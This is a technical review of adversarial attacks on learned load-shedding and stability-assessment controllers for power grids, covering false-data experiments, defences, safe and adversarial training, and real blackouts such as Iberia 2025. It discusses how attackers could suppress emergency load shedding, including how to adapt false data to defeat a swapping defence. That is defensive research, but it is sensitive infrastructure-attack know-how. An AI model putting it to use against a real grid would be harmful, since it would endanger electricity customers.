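*Securing Cyber-Physical LFC Systems* (Dini, Sheshyekani and Dagdougui, 2026) simulates an attack on load frequency control in the 39-bus system, divided into three areas with one agent each. The attacker added random errors to the first area's measurements of its frequency and the power it exchanged with its neighbours. Control in that area deteriorated severely, and the disturbance spread to the other two.

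The errors had a standard deviation of 0.02, but Dini and colleagues give no unit. If they measured frequency per unit, that is 1.2 hertz on a 60-hertz grid, and any controller might struggle. If they measured it in hertz, the errors were small, which makes the result more worrying.

The false data stopped after 60 seconds, but their effect lasted several seconds longer because one of the agent's inputs, a running total of past control errors, still contained the false values. The UVLS agent keeps a false reading among its ten snapshots for only about a second, but that is long enough to matter after a fault.

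### Networks that decide when shedding starts

A control scheme can also use a neural network to decide whether emergency action is necessary. The network classifies the grid as stable or unstable from voltages recorded just after a fault, and an unstable result triggers emergency control. Another controller may then choose how much load to cut. The classifiers in Justin and Paternain's UFLS design instead predict whether the agent has already shed enough load.

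In *On Credibility of Adversarial Examples against Learning-Based Grid Voltage Stability Assessment*, Song, Tan and colleagues attacked a voltage stability classifier on the 39-bus system. They simulated 6,536 faults, each lasting 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, with many motors among the loads. The classifier receives one second of voltages from all 39 buses, sampled 100 times per second, or 3,900 values. It classified 99.5% of validation cases correctly, with no false alarms.

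Random errors barely affected the classifier, which was still 99.3% accurate. Song and colleagues limited these errors to 0.2 p.u. and drew them from such a wide distribution that about 84% were exactly at that limit. The fast gradient sign method, with the same limit, reduced accuracy to 45.4%. The random errors were almost as large as the chosen ones, so nearly all of the difference comes from the pattern of the errors. The gap is probably wider than it would be for a load-shedding agent, because random errors cancel more completely across the classifier's 3,900 inputs than across the agent's 110.

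An error of 0.2 p.u., however, is large enough to make a voltage of 0.75 p.u. look like 0.95 p.u., which would also fool an under-voltage relay. The experiment shows how much more harmful chosen errors are than random ones, but not that the classifier fails under changes too small for an operator to notice.

### How a wrong classification affects customers

A missed instability delays load shedding. The classifier needs a full second of data after the fault clears, and one second was the longest delay at which Otomega and Van Cutsem's rule-based controllers still saved their simulated grid. If the classifier waits for another full second of data after each miss, shedding starts after two seconds with one miss and after three with two. A three-second delay was too long in those simulations. The comparison is rough because the grids differed and the delays were measured from slightly different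 starting points. A scheme that reclassified the latest second of data every 0.1 seconds would correct a single miss sooner, so the attacker would have to keep falsifying the measurements.

A false alarm causes the scheme to disconnect customers while the grid is recovering by itself. One wrong classification is enough, because a later correct one does not reconnect them. Most faults end in a normal recovery, so an attacker would have more opportunities to cause false alarms than missed instabilities, but a false alarm would usually do less damage than a missed instability.

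Song and colleagues report only overall accuracy under attack, without separating missed instabilities from false alarms. An accuracy near 50% could mean that the classifier misses nearly every instability, that it raises an alarm after nearly every harmless fault, or something in between, and these are very different failures for a utility. Wan and colleagues' experiment is more informative here because the attacker chose one harmful outcome and the researchers measured how voltage recovered.

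### How much access an attacker needs

In an input-specific attack, such as those of Wan and colleagues, the attacker computes new false data for each set of true measurements. A universal attack uses patterns prepared in advance that work on many inputs, so the attacker doesn't need to read the true measurements.

Song and colleagues tested four input-specific attacks and two universal ones while varying the number of buses with false voltages. The table shows some of the results for an attacker who knew the classifier's parameters.

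| Attack | Type | Buses falsified | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast gradient sign | Input-specific | 15 | 84.2 |
| Fast gradient sign | Input-specific | 20 | 45.5 |
| DeepFool | Input-specific | 35 | 8.0 |
| Carlini–Wagner | Input-specific | 39 | 15.5 |
| Universal perturbation | Universal | 20 | 99.2 |
| Universal perturbation | Universal | 25 | 50.0 |
| Universal network | Universal | 15 | 99.2 |
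| Universal network | Universal | 20 | 62.8 |

DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack both search for the smallest change that alters the classification. They did the most harm, but only when the attacker controlled most or all of the buses. They largely failed when the attacker did not know the classifier's parameters. The universal perturbation is one fixed pattern, while the universal network generates patterns from random numbers. Both worked about equally well whether or not the attacker knew the classifier's parameters.

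Song and colleagues consider universal attacks more credible than input-specific ones. For an input-specific attack on their classifier, the attacker must first collect the whole second of true voltages and then replace them before the classifier receives them. Song and colleagues also argue that an intruder with full control of the data inside a control centre would have little reason to make subtle changes, because they could alter the classifier's output directly. That objection applies too to Wan and colleagues' strongest attacker, who can rewrite an agent's entire input, including its stored readings, and so may also be able to block its orders.

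Song and colleagues derive a rule of thumb from these results that an attacker has to falsify data from about half the buses. The true number could be lower, because they tested only one set of buses for each number and a better-chosen set might do more harm. They did not test every set because there are more than 635 million ways to choose 10 buses out of 39.

The rule also gives no reason to think the UVLS benchmark is safe. Wan and colleagues' agents receive voltages from only four buses, so an attacker who could control those four readings would control every voltage the agents use. Relying on a few well-placed sensors makes an agent simpler to build and train, but it also means an attacker has fewer sensors to reach.

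### Detecting false data by disagreement

Song and colleagues also tried to detect attacks by giving the same measurements to many networks and checking whether they agreed. They measure disagreement by entropy:

H = −Σ p · ln p

Here *p* is the share of networks that give each answer. If all 40 networks agree, H is zero. If 30 output "unstable" and 10 output "stable", H is about 0.56, close to the maximum of 0.69. When H exceeds a set threshold, the system treats the data as false and passes them to a human expert.

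Forty full-size networks detected 99.2% of the false data while mistakenly flagging up to 8% of genuine cases. Another design used 39 small networks, one for each bus, and randomly switched off some of their connections. It detected 73.8% of the false data, and a majority vote among the networks gave the correct answer for the rest. This took less than a millisecond.

The speed would suit load shedding, but referring cases to an expert would take too long. At an 8% false-alarm rate, about one genuine case in twelve would wait for a person while motors stalled. Song and colleagues computed the false data using a single, separate network. An attacker who knew about the group of networks could look for false data that produced the same result in all of them, and the experiment doesn't show how well detection would work against such an attack.

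### A second classifier study

Li, Zhang and Li (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Resilience in Power Systems*, attacked stability classifiers on the 39-bus system by changing some data with the fast gradient sign method and setting other data to zero to simulate lost messages. Their own classifier combines a network that tracks voltages over time with one that represents the connections between buses. It was 96.66% accurate when the attacker knew its parameters and 94.13% accurate when the attacker used a substitute model. Simpler methods were between 83% and 88% accurate.

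These figures are for classifiers trained on similar attacks. Li and colleagues do not report how an ordinarily trained classifier would have performed, so the study gives little evidence of how vulnerable one would be. They attribute the lower accuracy against the less informed attacker to training on weaker attacks. Because the training data differed too, the result doesn't show that knowing less helps an attacker.

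Random noise was a bigger problem for Li and colleagues' classifier, reducing its accuracy from 99.32% to 92.49% when the noise was roughly 1% of the signal and to 85.28% at about 3%. Song and colleagues' classifier withstood much larger random errors, perhaps because the errors could cancel out over its full second of data, whereas Li and colleagues designed theirs to work with as little as 0.03 seconds. If this explanation is right, waiting for more measurements makes an emergency controller less sensitive to noise but leaves less time to save the grid.

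### Comparison with the load-shedding experiment

The indirect evidence matches Wan and colleagues' results most clearly in showing that attacks can work without access to the target's parameters. Wan and colleagues' false data, computed on one agent, also misled two others. Song and colleagues' fast gradient sign attack, computed on a substitute network, reduced accuracy to 56.7%, and Shereen and colleagues' attackers worked on controllers they had not trained against. Keeping a controller's parameters secret therefore seems a weak protection on its own. In all three studies, though, the attacker had a good simulation of the target grid or data from such a simulation, which an outsider might lack.

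A ranking of attacks from one grid task is a poor guide to another, because different attacks worked best in different studies. Wan and colleagues' recovery-targeted attacks did much more harm when they took several small steps, but the one-step attack on the stability classifier did more harm than the multi-step version when 20 buses were falsified. Attacks that changed few inputs transferred best between load-shedding agents, but attacks that searched for the smallest change to the classifier's input transferred worst.

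The ranking of learning algorithms by robustness also varies between experiments. PPO agents withstood false data better than A2C agents in the microgrid, but lost more reward than A2C agents in Chen and colleagues' tests. In the load-shedding experiment, transferred attacks harmed the PPO agent less than the DQN agent. Differences in training and task may matter more than the choice of algorithm.

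Harm to a grid is also hard to estimate from the indirect results. Wan and colleagues' untargeted attacks increased the SAC agent's loss up to fourfold but left voltage recovery almost unchanged. Chen and colleagues' main attack was also untargeted, and they measured its effect mainly by reward, so a five- or sixfold loss in their tests need not mean that physical damage increased by the same factor.

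The most useful experiment to borrow from this work would be a universal attack on a load-shedding agent, using a fixed pattern of false data prepared in advance. Wan and colleagues' attacker has to read the true measurements and compute new false data every 0.1 seconds. A universal attack would require neither, so the time limit that makes query attacks impractical would no longer apply. However, a fixed pattern might fail because the agent's input changes quickly as voltage falls and load is disconnected. Nobody appears to have tested this.

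## Defences and how well they have been tested

Researchers appear to have tested only two defences on load-shedding agents under attack. Both rearrange the agent's recent measurements, and both reduced the harm considerably, but nobody has reported testing them against an attacker who knows how they work. Other methods train agents to respect safety limits or to withstand false data, but their developers tested them with accurate measurements or on other tasks. The simplest safeguard is to keep conventional relays in service as a backup to the agent, but nobody has published a test of this under attack.

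### Replacing or swapping the newest measurements

The two defences in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Emergency Control* search the agent's stored measurements for the snapshot that differs most from the newest one. One defence, called replacement, overwrites the newest snapshot with that older one, and the other, called swapping, exchanges the two.

Wan and colleagues reason that an attacker will mostly alter the newest snapshot, because it influences the agent most. True measurements usually change little from one snapshot to the next, so the snapshot least like a falsified one should be close to the true values. This reasoning fits the saliency attacks better than the gradient-sign attacks, which change all the readings by similar amounts.

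The defences can still work against gradient-sign attacks, because each error is harmful only in its intended position in the sequence of readings. In the earlier worked example, the attacker reported voltages of 0.848 and then 0.867 p.u., which lowered the invented agent's score to −0.05 and stopped it from shedding load. With replacement, the agent receives 0.848 twice and scores 0.52. With swapping, it receives 0.867 and then 0.848, which looks like a falling voltage, and scores 0.90. It correctly sheds load in both cases.

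The table shows how the SAC agent performed with each defence. Without a defence, the recovery-targeted attacks produced bad-recovery ratios of 0.269 to 0.394.

| Attack | Reward, replacement | Bad-recovery ratio, replacement | Reward, swapping | Bad-recovery ratio, swapping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −2,415 | 0.007 | −2,415 | 0.007 |
| RT-FGSM | −5,409 | 0.007 | −11,904 | 0.143 |
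| RT-IFGSM | −8,709 | 0.159 | −2,779 | 0.032 |
| RT-MIFGSM | −6,627 | 0.132 | −10,273 | 0.145 |
| RT-JSMA | −2,595 | 0.082 | −10,297 | 0.176 |
| RT-MJSMA | −2,648 | 0.083 | −11,742 | 0.177 |

Averaged over the five attacks, replacement removed about three-quarters of the increase in the bad-recovery ratio, and swapping removed a little over three-fifths. Swapping did better than replacement only against RT-IFGSM, which was also weaker than the other attacks in this test. Its perturbation score was 0.044, compared with 0.060 when the agent had no defence.

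Some of the repairs were less complete than the rewards suggest. Under the two saliency attacks, replacement brought the reward almost back to normal, but voltage was still below the recovery criterion about 8% of the time, roughly twelve times the normal share. If the simulations lasted eight seconds, voltage was below the criterion for about two-thirds of a second.

The defences helped less against untargeted attacks. The agent's reward was between −5,719 and −9,539 without a defence, between −5,171 and −7,652 with replacement, and between −3,975 and −7,024 with swapping. If these attacks mainly cause needless load shedding, neither defence prevents most of it.

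Replacement also worked when false data computed on the SAC agent was used against the DQN and PPO agents. Wan and colleagues report that it improved the DQN agent's reward by a factor of about 7.76 and the PPO agent's by about 3.81, roughly offsetting the harm from the attacks. In the one emergency they show in detail, every voltage stayed above the recovery criterion.

### The claim of less than 5%

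Wan and colleagues also write that replacement brings the bad-recovery ratio below 5% when the agent always uses it. Four of the five recovery-targeted results in the table are above 5%, and the worst is 15.9%.

The difference probably comes from *p*, the share of decisions at which the defence is active. The 5% figure is for *p* = 1. The researchers do not state which value they used for the table, but they found that protection improved as *p* rose, so a lower value would explain the weaker result. In that case, the table understates the protection that replacement can give.

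They also present *p* as a way to make the defence unpredictable, since an attacker cannot know at which decisions it will be active. However, the best reported protection comes at *p* = 1, when the defence is always active, so making it less predictable gives up some of that protection.

### Old data when voltage changes fast

Both defences rely on recent snapshots being similar, and they are least similar just after a fault. Suppose the invented agent is not under attack and voltage falls from 0.93 to 0.89 p.u. in one step. Without either defence, its score is 0.90 and it sheds load at once. With replacement, it receives 0.93 twice, its score is −0.30 and it does nothing. Swapping is worse because the agent receives 0.89 and then 0.93, an apparent rise, and its score is −1.10.

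Choosing the most different snapshot adds to the problem. If Wan and colleagues kept ten snapshots 0.1 seconds apart, as Huang and colleagues did, the chosen one can be up to 0.9 seconds old. Shortly after a fault, it may still show the normal voltage from before the fault. The agent would then have a normal reading in the position that matters most, at the time when load shedding does the most good.

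The distance between snapshots also includes the fractions of load still connected. When an agent cuts half the load at a bus, one of these fractions changes by 0.5, which is more than most voltages change during a recovery. The defence may then choose a snapshot from before the cut, when all the load was still connected.

These problems had little effect in the tests without an attack, however. Both defences lowered the reward from −2,301 to −2,415, or about 5%, and left the bad-recovery ratio at 0.007. The agent still had its other snapshots, which probably limited the damage. But these are averages, and if the test faults resembled Huang and colleagues', about half needed no load shedding. A low value of *p* would also have reduced the loss of reward. The result would be more convincing if it covered severe faults separately, with the defence always active.

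Without an attack, the two defences gave exactly the same reward, −2,414.66, which is also odd, because they give the agent different inputs. Wan and colleagues do not explain this.

### An attacker who knows the defence

The attacks in these tests were designed without taking the defences into account. Wan and colleagues argue that knowing about the defences would not help an attacker much. They expect that spreading the changes more evenly over the snapshots would weaken the attack, and they say that concentrating the changes on an older snapshot "may not influence" the defences. They report no test of either option.

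The invented agent suggests that the answer could differ between the two defences. An attacker who expects the readings to be swapped can reverse the signs of the errors and prevent shedding with changes of just over 0.011 p.u., compared with 0.006 without a defence. Swapping would offer only modest protection once the attacker knew about it. With replacement, the attacker would have to raise the older reading by more than 0.045 p.u., about as much as it takes to fool a relay. But replacement removes the voltage trend entirely, so the agent works like a relay with an out-of-date reading. A real agent keeps most of its snapshots, so it would lose less information and probably gain less protection.

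*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) includes the kind of test that is missing here. Its defence detects suspicious observations and cleans them before the agent uses them. The researchers first attacked the agent alone, then designed attacks against the agent and the defence together. Reward was up to 28% lower under the combined attack than under the ordinary one, with the largest drop on a simulated four-legged robot, but in some cases it was higher. A similar experiment on the RLGC benchmark would show whether replacement protects the grid or only defeats attacks designed for an unprotected agent.

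### Training agents to respect safety limits

Safe reinforcement learning adds a safety requirement to an agent's training. Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues applied it to under-voltage load shedding (UVLS) on the 39-bus system in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems* (2020). They began with augmented random search, which makes many random changes to a neural network's weights and simulates faults with each altered network. It then moves the weights towards the changes that earned the most reward.

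Their safety-constrained version adds a function *f* that is positive as long as every voltage is within its limits. From 1.5 seconds after the fault clears, it is:

f = 0.275² − (largest value of (V − 1.225)² at any bus)

The safety term *f* is positive when every voltage is between 0.95 and 1.5 p.u., though earlier in the recovery the lower limit follows the steps of the recovery criterion. The agent learns to maximise *r* + λ · *f*, where *r* is the usual reward and λ sets the weight given to safety. In the simpler of two ways to set λ, the training program doubles it after any round in which a simulated fault broke the limits and halves it after any other round.

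The function is largest at 1.225 p.u., so it keeps rewarding higher voltage after the voltage meets the recovery criterion. This gives the agent a reason to leave a margin, which Huang and colleagues' reward did not. But it also favours voltages above 1.1 p.u., which Otomega and Van Cutsem count as overvoltage.

A second method uses a barrier function, a penalty that grows without limit as voltage approaches the required level. In *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems*, Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) subtract a multiple of this penalty from the reward:

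B = Σᵢ 1 / (Vᵢ − required voltage)²

The penalty formula does not support Vu and colleagues' conclusion that voltage will "almost surely" never fall below the required level. They argue that training keeps the reward from falling to minus infinity, which would happen if a bus were exactly at that level. But the penalty is finite below the required level and shrinks as voltage falls further. When the required voltage is 0.90 p.u., a bus at 0.85 incurs a penalty of 400, the same as a bus at 0.95, and a bus at 0.80 incurs only 100. A bus can also fall below the required voltage without ever being exactly at it, because the requirement rises in sudden steps and the simulator checks voltage only at intervals. The ordinary reward still penalises low voltage, which gives the agent an incentive to correct it, but that penalty is finite and so does not guarantee that voltage stays above the required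 level.

### Results on the 39-bus system

Both methods improved recovery in simulation. The agents could cut up to 20% of the initial load at buses 4, 7 and 18 at each step. They trained on nine scenarios, which combined three fault locations with fault durations of 0, 0.15 and 0.28 seconds. The two longer durations are much longer than those in Huang and colleagues' training.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control* (Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) compared two safety-training methods with ordinary random search. After a 0.15-second fault at bus 4, the ordinary agent failed to return buses 7, 8 and 18 to 0.9 p.u. within 0.5 seconds, and buses 8 and 18 to 0.95 p.u. within 1.5 seconds. Both safety-trained agents met the voltage recovery criterion at all four monitored buses. They also did better than the ordinary agent after a 0.15-second fault at bus 7, where no fault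 had occurred during training.

The test was small, and only the fault at bus 7 was new to the agents, since the fault at bus 4 was one of the nine training scenarios. Vu and colleagues discuss the voltages but not how much load each agent shed, so the safety-trained agents may have done better partly by disconnecting more customers. None of the tests included false measurements.

### Why a safety constraint gives no guarantee under attack

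The safety function and the barrier are used only during training, when the simulator supplies them with the true voltages. After training, the agent is an ordinary neural network that turns measurements into load cuts. Even a perfect result would show only that the agent acts safely when its measurements are accurate. If an attacker replaces the true measurements *s* with *s′*, the agent takes the action π(*s′*), and training on accurate data does not show whether that action is safe in state *s*.

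Checking the constraint during operation would not solve this if the check relied on the same data. Suppose the true voltage at every bus is 0.93 p.u. two seconds after a fault clears, but the reported voltage is 0.96 p.u. The safety function is −0.011 for the true voltage and +0.005 for the reported one, so the check would pass even though the grid is violating the limit.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, found that in many tasks an agent could earn more reward by breaking its safety constraint. In these tasks, the best agent that obeys the constraint on average uses its entire allowance of violations, because using less would reduce its reward. False data that cause even slightly more violations therefore push it over the limit.

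Load shedding has a similar tension, since each cut lowers the reward. The rule for adjusting λ may bring the agent back towards the limit, because it halves the weight on safety whenever a round of training passes without a violation. The match is not exact, because the UVLS reward also penalises slow recovery.

Liu and colleagues showed the effect on simulated robots. A car earned reward for driving fast but incurred a cost when it broke a speed limit or left its track. Its average cost rose from 0.16 without an attack to 184 with false data limited to 0.05 on the task's scale, while its reward increased from 561 to 625. An operator who monitored only the reward would have thought the car was doing better than usual.

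They also derived a limit on the harm from one false observation:

increase in cost ≤ 2 · L · ε · C · [p + γ/(1−γ)]

*L* measures how quickly the agent's action probabilities change with its input, ε is the largest allowed change in that input, *C* is the largest cost at one step, and *p* is the highest probability that the next state is unsafe. If false data can shift the action probabilities by one percentage point, and γ is 0.99, a single false observation can increase the total cost by up to about twice the largest one-step cost. For attacks on every decision, the corresponding limit is informative only if the shift stays below about a quarter of a percentage point, because above that the limit exceeds the highest total cost the agent could incur.

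A real guarantee would have to cover every allowed sequence of false data over the whole emergency. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) frames the problem this way, with an attacker who chooses a change at each step and an agent that must never enter an unsafe state. For an eight-second emergency on the RLGC benchmark, the guarantee would have to cover 80 decisions, each with its own false input. Nobody appears to have published such a guarantee for load shedding.

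### Training on false data

Adversarial training exposes the agent to attacks while it learns, so that it learns actions that work even when its measurements are false. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) applied this to topology control, in which an agent relieves overloaded lines by changing how the grid is connected.

Chung and Zhang tested adversarial training on hourly voltage regulation in a 123-bus distribution network. Their agents trained without attacks for the first 1,000 of 9,000 episodes. After that, half of the training updates used false voltages, each within 0.1 p.u. of the true value. One agent trained against the fast gradient sign method and another against projected gradient descent, a stronger, multi-step attack.

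| Training | Violations under the one-step attack | Violations under the multi-step attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| One-step attack | 0 | 257 |
| Multi-step attack | 0 | 0 |

These are totals over 50 simulated days. The agent trained against the weaker attack was still vulnerable to the stronger one, so the choice of attack in training matters a lot. However, the comparison probably overstates the benefit of adversarial training, because the agent trained without it caused 650 violations even when it was not attacked. That agent had learned the basic task less well than the other two, so some of their advantage may come from having learned the task better.

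Robot experiments show the same dependence on the training attack. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated ball that had to move quickly within safety boundaries. An agent trained against one strong attack had an average safety cost of 4.58 under that attack, but 29.32 under another whose false data was linked from step to step and built up over time. The paper's method, which estimates the highest safety cost such linked changes could produce, had a cost of 1.56 under the second attack and 6.62 under the first. Linked changes matter for load shedding because an attacker has to keep suppressing load cuts over many decisions.

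Making an agent more robust can also worsen its normal performance. Liu and colleagues' adversarial training reduced the speeding car's cost under attack from 184 to less than 0.1, while training on random noise left it at 184. Without an attack, the adversarially trained agent earned about 10% less reward than the original on this task and about 40% less on a second driving task. In load shedding, a robust agent might similarly disconnect customers as a precaution in emergencies without an attack.

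"Robust" can also describe an agent that withstands attacks on the grid itself rather than on its measurements. Mazaheri Khamaneh, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks*, trained an agent to control batteries after an attacker forced up to four generators to reduce their output. On 30-bus and 57-bus systems, it kept the grid within its limits in all 500 test scenarios and needed 0.21 milliseconds per decision. On average, its costs differed from those of a conventional optimiser by 5.2% on the smaller system and 2.04% on the larger. The attacker did not falsify the agent's measurements, so these results don't show how well it would handle false data.

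None of these studies trained an agent to shed load after a fault. The closest may be a 2024 study by Selim and colleagues, cited by Chung and Zhang, in which an agent sheds load and adjusts local energy sources during cyberattacks on a distribution network. Adversarial training for UVLS would need to include attacks that target voltage recovery, since Wan and colleagues' untargeted attacks barely affected it. An agent trained only against untargeted attacks could learn to avoid unnecessary load shedding but still be easy to manipulate into shedding none.

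### Limits and checks outside the agent

Engineers can also restrict an agent's actions, whatever measurements it receives. The load-shedding experiments already limit each cut to 20% or 50% of the load at a bus, depending on the agent, but nobody has reported varying these limits to see how much they reduce the harm from an attack.

A limit on how much load the agent can shed per step probably offers little protection by itself, because an agent limited to 20% per step can still disconnect all the load at a bus in half a second. A limit on total shedding would be more useful against needless shedding, but it could stop the agent from shedding enough in a severe emergency. Neither limit helps against a recovery-targeted attack, because shedding nothing is always within the limit.

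Cross-checks between measurements could detect both kinds of attack. Chung and Zhang cite a 2016 method by Isozaki and colleagues for detecting false voltages in distribution networks with many solar panels, which checks whether measurements from different places and times are consistent. Song and colleagues' detector, which compares the outputs of many neural networks, worked on a stability classifier. Such checks have only been proposed for load-shedding agents. A fault makes true voltages change abruptly, so a check on consistency over time is most likely to raise false alarms when the agent is needed. If an alarm disables the agent, an attacker could also trigger one deliberately to stop it from acting.

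Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a different kind of check, a safety shield that simulates each action before it takes effect and blocks it if the consequences are unsafe. In simulations of routine grid operation, agents without this structure were brittle under stress, while safety rules without a learned agent were too cautious. The shield works however badly the agent was trained, but its simulation starts from an estimate of the grid's present state, and it will predict the wrong future if that estimate comes from falsified measurements. For load shedding, the shield would also need to finish within 0.1 seconds and to order a cut when the agent wrongly proposes none.

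### Relays as a backup

A conventional under-voltage relay can shed load without the agent. It measures voltage at its own substation, so data falsified on the way to a central agent do not affect it. But if the relay and the agent rely on the same sensor and its measurement is falsified, both may fail.

A grid that fell back on relays would still have some emergency control, but relays would not always restore voltage in time. In Vu and colleagues' simulations, relays failed to bring bus 4 back to the required voltage after a 0.08-second fault at bus 3, while an agent trained with ordinary random search succeeded. Relays also can't undo needless shedding, because they only disconnect load.

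The relays' timing would need care. If a relay acts as quickly as the agent, both may cut load in response to the same voltage dip, but if it waits too long, the motors will already have stalled. A relay that waited half a second would let the agent make about five decisions first. The relay might still act early enough, since Otomega and Van Cutsem's simulated grid survived delays of up to one second.

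Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement with an agent under attack. Huang and colleagues already simulated relays on the same 39-bus task, so repeating Wan and colleagues' attacks with relays in service should require little new software. The test would show how much harm the attacks still cause when the agent is not the grid's only protection.

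## Evidence from operating power grids

As of December 2026, there are no public reports of a utility letting a learned agent shed load without human approval, or of an attack on such an agent outside a simulation. The real-world evidence therefore comes from related uses of reinforcement learning and from blackouts that did not involve learned agents. The blackouts show how important it is to shed load in time, and how shedding can fail when the underlying problem is high voltage.

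### Learned controllers in service

A utility could be running a trial without announcing it, so the lack of public reports doesn't prove that there are no trials. But public claims that AI already runs the grid need checking. The University of Arkansas' *DOE Funds U of A Research to Safeguard the AI* (2026) describes AI as making "split-second decisions that keep electricity flowing", but names no system that does so. It also mentions detecting faults and classifying events, but neither use requires an agent that disconnects customers.

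The nearest field use is routine voltage control. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation and Control* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype SAC agent installed in the control centre of the power company in China's Jiangsu province. The agent exchanges data with the company's grid-management software every five minutes and works out actions that keep voltages within limits and reduce losses. In 2024, Shi and colleagues reported another use of reinforcement learning for voltage control.

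Five minutes, 3,000 times the interval between decisions in the RLGC benchmark, is long enough for an operator or a conventional program to check what the agent proposes. If an action turns out badly, the next one can usually correct it. A load-shedding agent lacks that time to check and correct actions. Nobody can approve its orders ten times a second, so a utility that wanted human approval would have to restrict the agent to emergencies that develop over minutes.

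Field evidence also builds up more slowly for load shedding than for a controller that acts every five minutes, which makes 288 decisions a day. By the rule of thumb for noise tests, showing that a shedding agent fails in fewer than 1% of severe emergencies would take about 300 emergencies without a failure, and a single utility might wait decades for that many. A utility could instead feed live measurements to an agent and record its orders without carrying them out. This would test the agent on real instrument errors but would not show how the grid would have responded. No such trial of a load-shedding agent appears to be public.

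### Attacks on real grids

No agents are known to be in service, so the absence of known attacks on them is almost no evidence of how vulnerable they would be. Attackers have disconnected customers by simpler means. In December 2015, intruders in the networks of three Ukrainian distribution companies opened circuit breakers remotely and cut off about 225,000 customers. They did not need to deceive a controller because they could operate the equipment themselves. This case fits Song and colleagues' objection to subtle attacks well, since they argue that an intruder with full control has more direct options.

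An attacker might still falsify measurements if they can access the data but not the breakers, or if they want the result to look like an ordinary malfunction. No public case involving load shedding has shown an attacker doing so for either reason.

### Britain in 2019 and South Australia in 2016

On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line in England. Over the next minute or so, an offshore wind farm, a gas-fired power station and many small generators lost output, and frequency on the 50-hertz system fell to 48.8 hertz. Relays automatically disconnected some customers, and frequency recovered. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, found that more than a million customers lost power. Supply returned within about 45 minutes, but rail disruption lasted for hours, partly because some trains had shut down when frequency dropped and needed a technician to restart them.

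Load shedding worked as intended in this case. An attack that caused the same amount of shedding on a healthy grid would do similar harm to customers with no benefit.

On 28 September 2016, storms in South Australia brought down transmission lines, and after a series of voltage dips nine wind farms cut their output by 456 megawatts in less than seven seconds. The main link to the neighbouring state of Victoria then overloaded and disconnected. The Australian Energy Market Operator found that frequency fell too fast for the relays to stop it by shedding load, and about 850,000 customers lost power.

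Frequency fell at about 6 hertz per second. At that rate, it takes a third of a second to drop from 49 hertz, where shedding begins, to 47 hertz, where generators may start to disconnect. An agent that decided every 0.1 seconds would make about three decisions in that time. An attacker would need to suppress very few of them, though even correct decisions might come too late on a grid in this condition.

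### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Continental Spain and Portugal lost power completely on 28 April 2025. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that more than 50 million people were without electricity, for up to 16 hours in parts of Spain. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, convened a panel of 49 experts to investigate, led by specialists from two unaffected operators. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* summarises the panel's conclusion that many interacting factors made voltage rise quickly in Spain, and that generators then disconnected one after another. There is no evidence that a cyberattack caused the blackout.

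Voltage was too high in this emergency, almost the reverse of the one in the UVLS benchmark. Many Spanish wind and solar plants lowered voltage by absorbing reactive power in a fixed proportion to the real power they produced. When their output fell, they absorbed less and voltage rose. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) estimates that a 500-megawatt reduction in output in the final minutes cut absorption by about 100 megavars, the unit for reactive power. A transformer near Granada then disconnected plants that were producing 355 megawatts and absorbing 165 megavars. That raised voltage elsewhere, and overvoltage protection disconnected more plants.

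| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and Iberia starts to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:20 | Relays disconnect the first block of Spanish customers |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
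| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the system collapses |

Spain's frequency relays first disconnect pumps at hydroelectric storage plants, at 49.5 hertz, and then disconnect customers in six stages between 49 and 48 hertz. ENTSO-E's expert panel on the 2025 Iberian blackout found that this shedding operated correctly at the transmission level. But Albustami and Taha report from the panel's findings that overvoltages were widespread before and during the load disconnection. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) says the automatic schemes were "unable to stop the blackout due to its overvoltage nature".

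Disconnecting load counters falling frequency but tends to raise voltage, which was already high. Albustami and Taha include load and pump disconnection among the changes that raised voltage in the final minute. Generators had been tripping for more than 20 seconds before the first customers lost power, so load shedding cannot have started the cascade, though it may have made the last few seconds worse.

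During Europe's first overvoltage blackout, Spanish voltage was above 1.1 p.u. for only 16 seconds, too short to count as a formal voltage violation. *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the panel's report, explains that the European incident rules count a violation only after 30 seconds.

In the panel's simulations, Iberia still lost synchronism with the rest of Europe when the system had more inertia to slow the fall in frequency, Power Magazine reports. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, likewise attributes the blackout to the balance of reactive power, not to a lack of inertia. The grid needed equipment that could absorb reactive power within seconds. About 58% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, was connected at 12:32, according to ENTSO-E, but operators had to switch in the rest by hand and ran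 out of time.

### Load shedding on a high-voltage grid

An agent trained only to restore frequency would probably have shed load as Spain's relays did. Training it on voltage as well might lead it to shed less load, or to disconnect the loads that would raise voltage least. But if it could only shed load, it could not have absorbed the excess reactive power.

The reward used to train the UVLS agents in the 39-bus experiments doesn't penalize high voltage. An agent with accurate measurements has little reason to shed load when voltage is high, but if an attacker made high voltage look low, the agent would disconnect customers and push voltage even higher.

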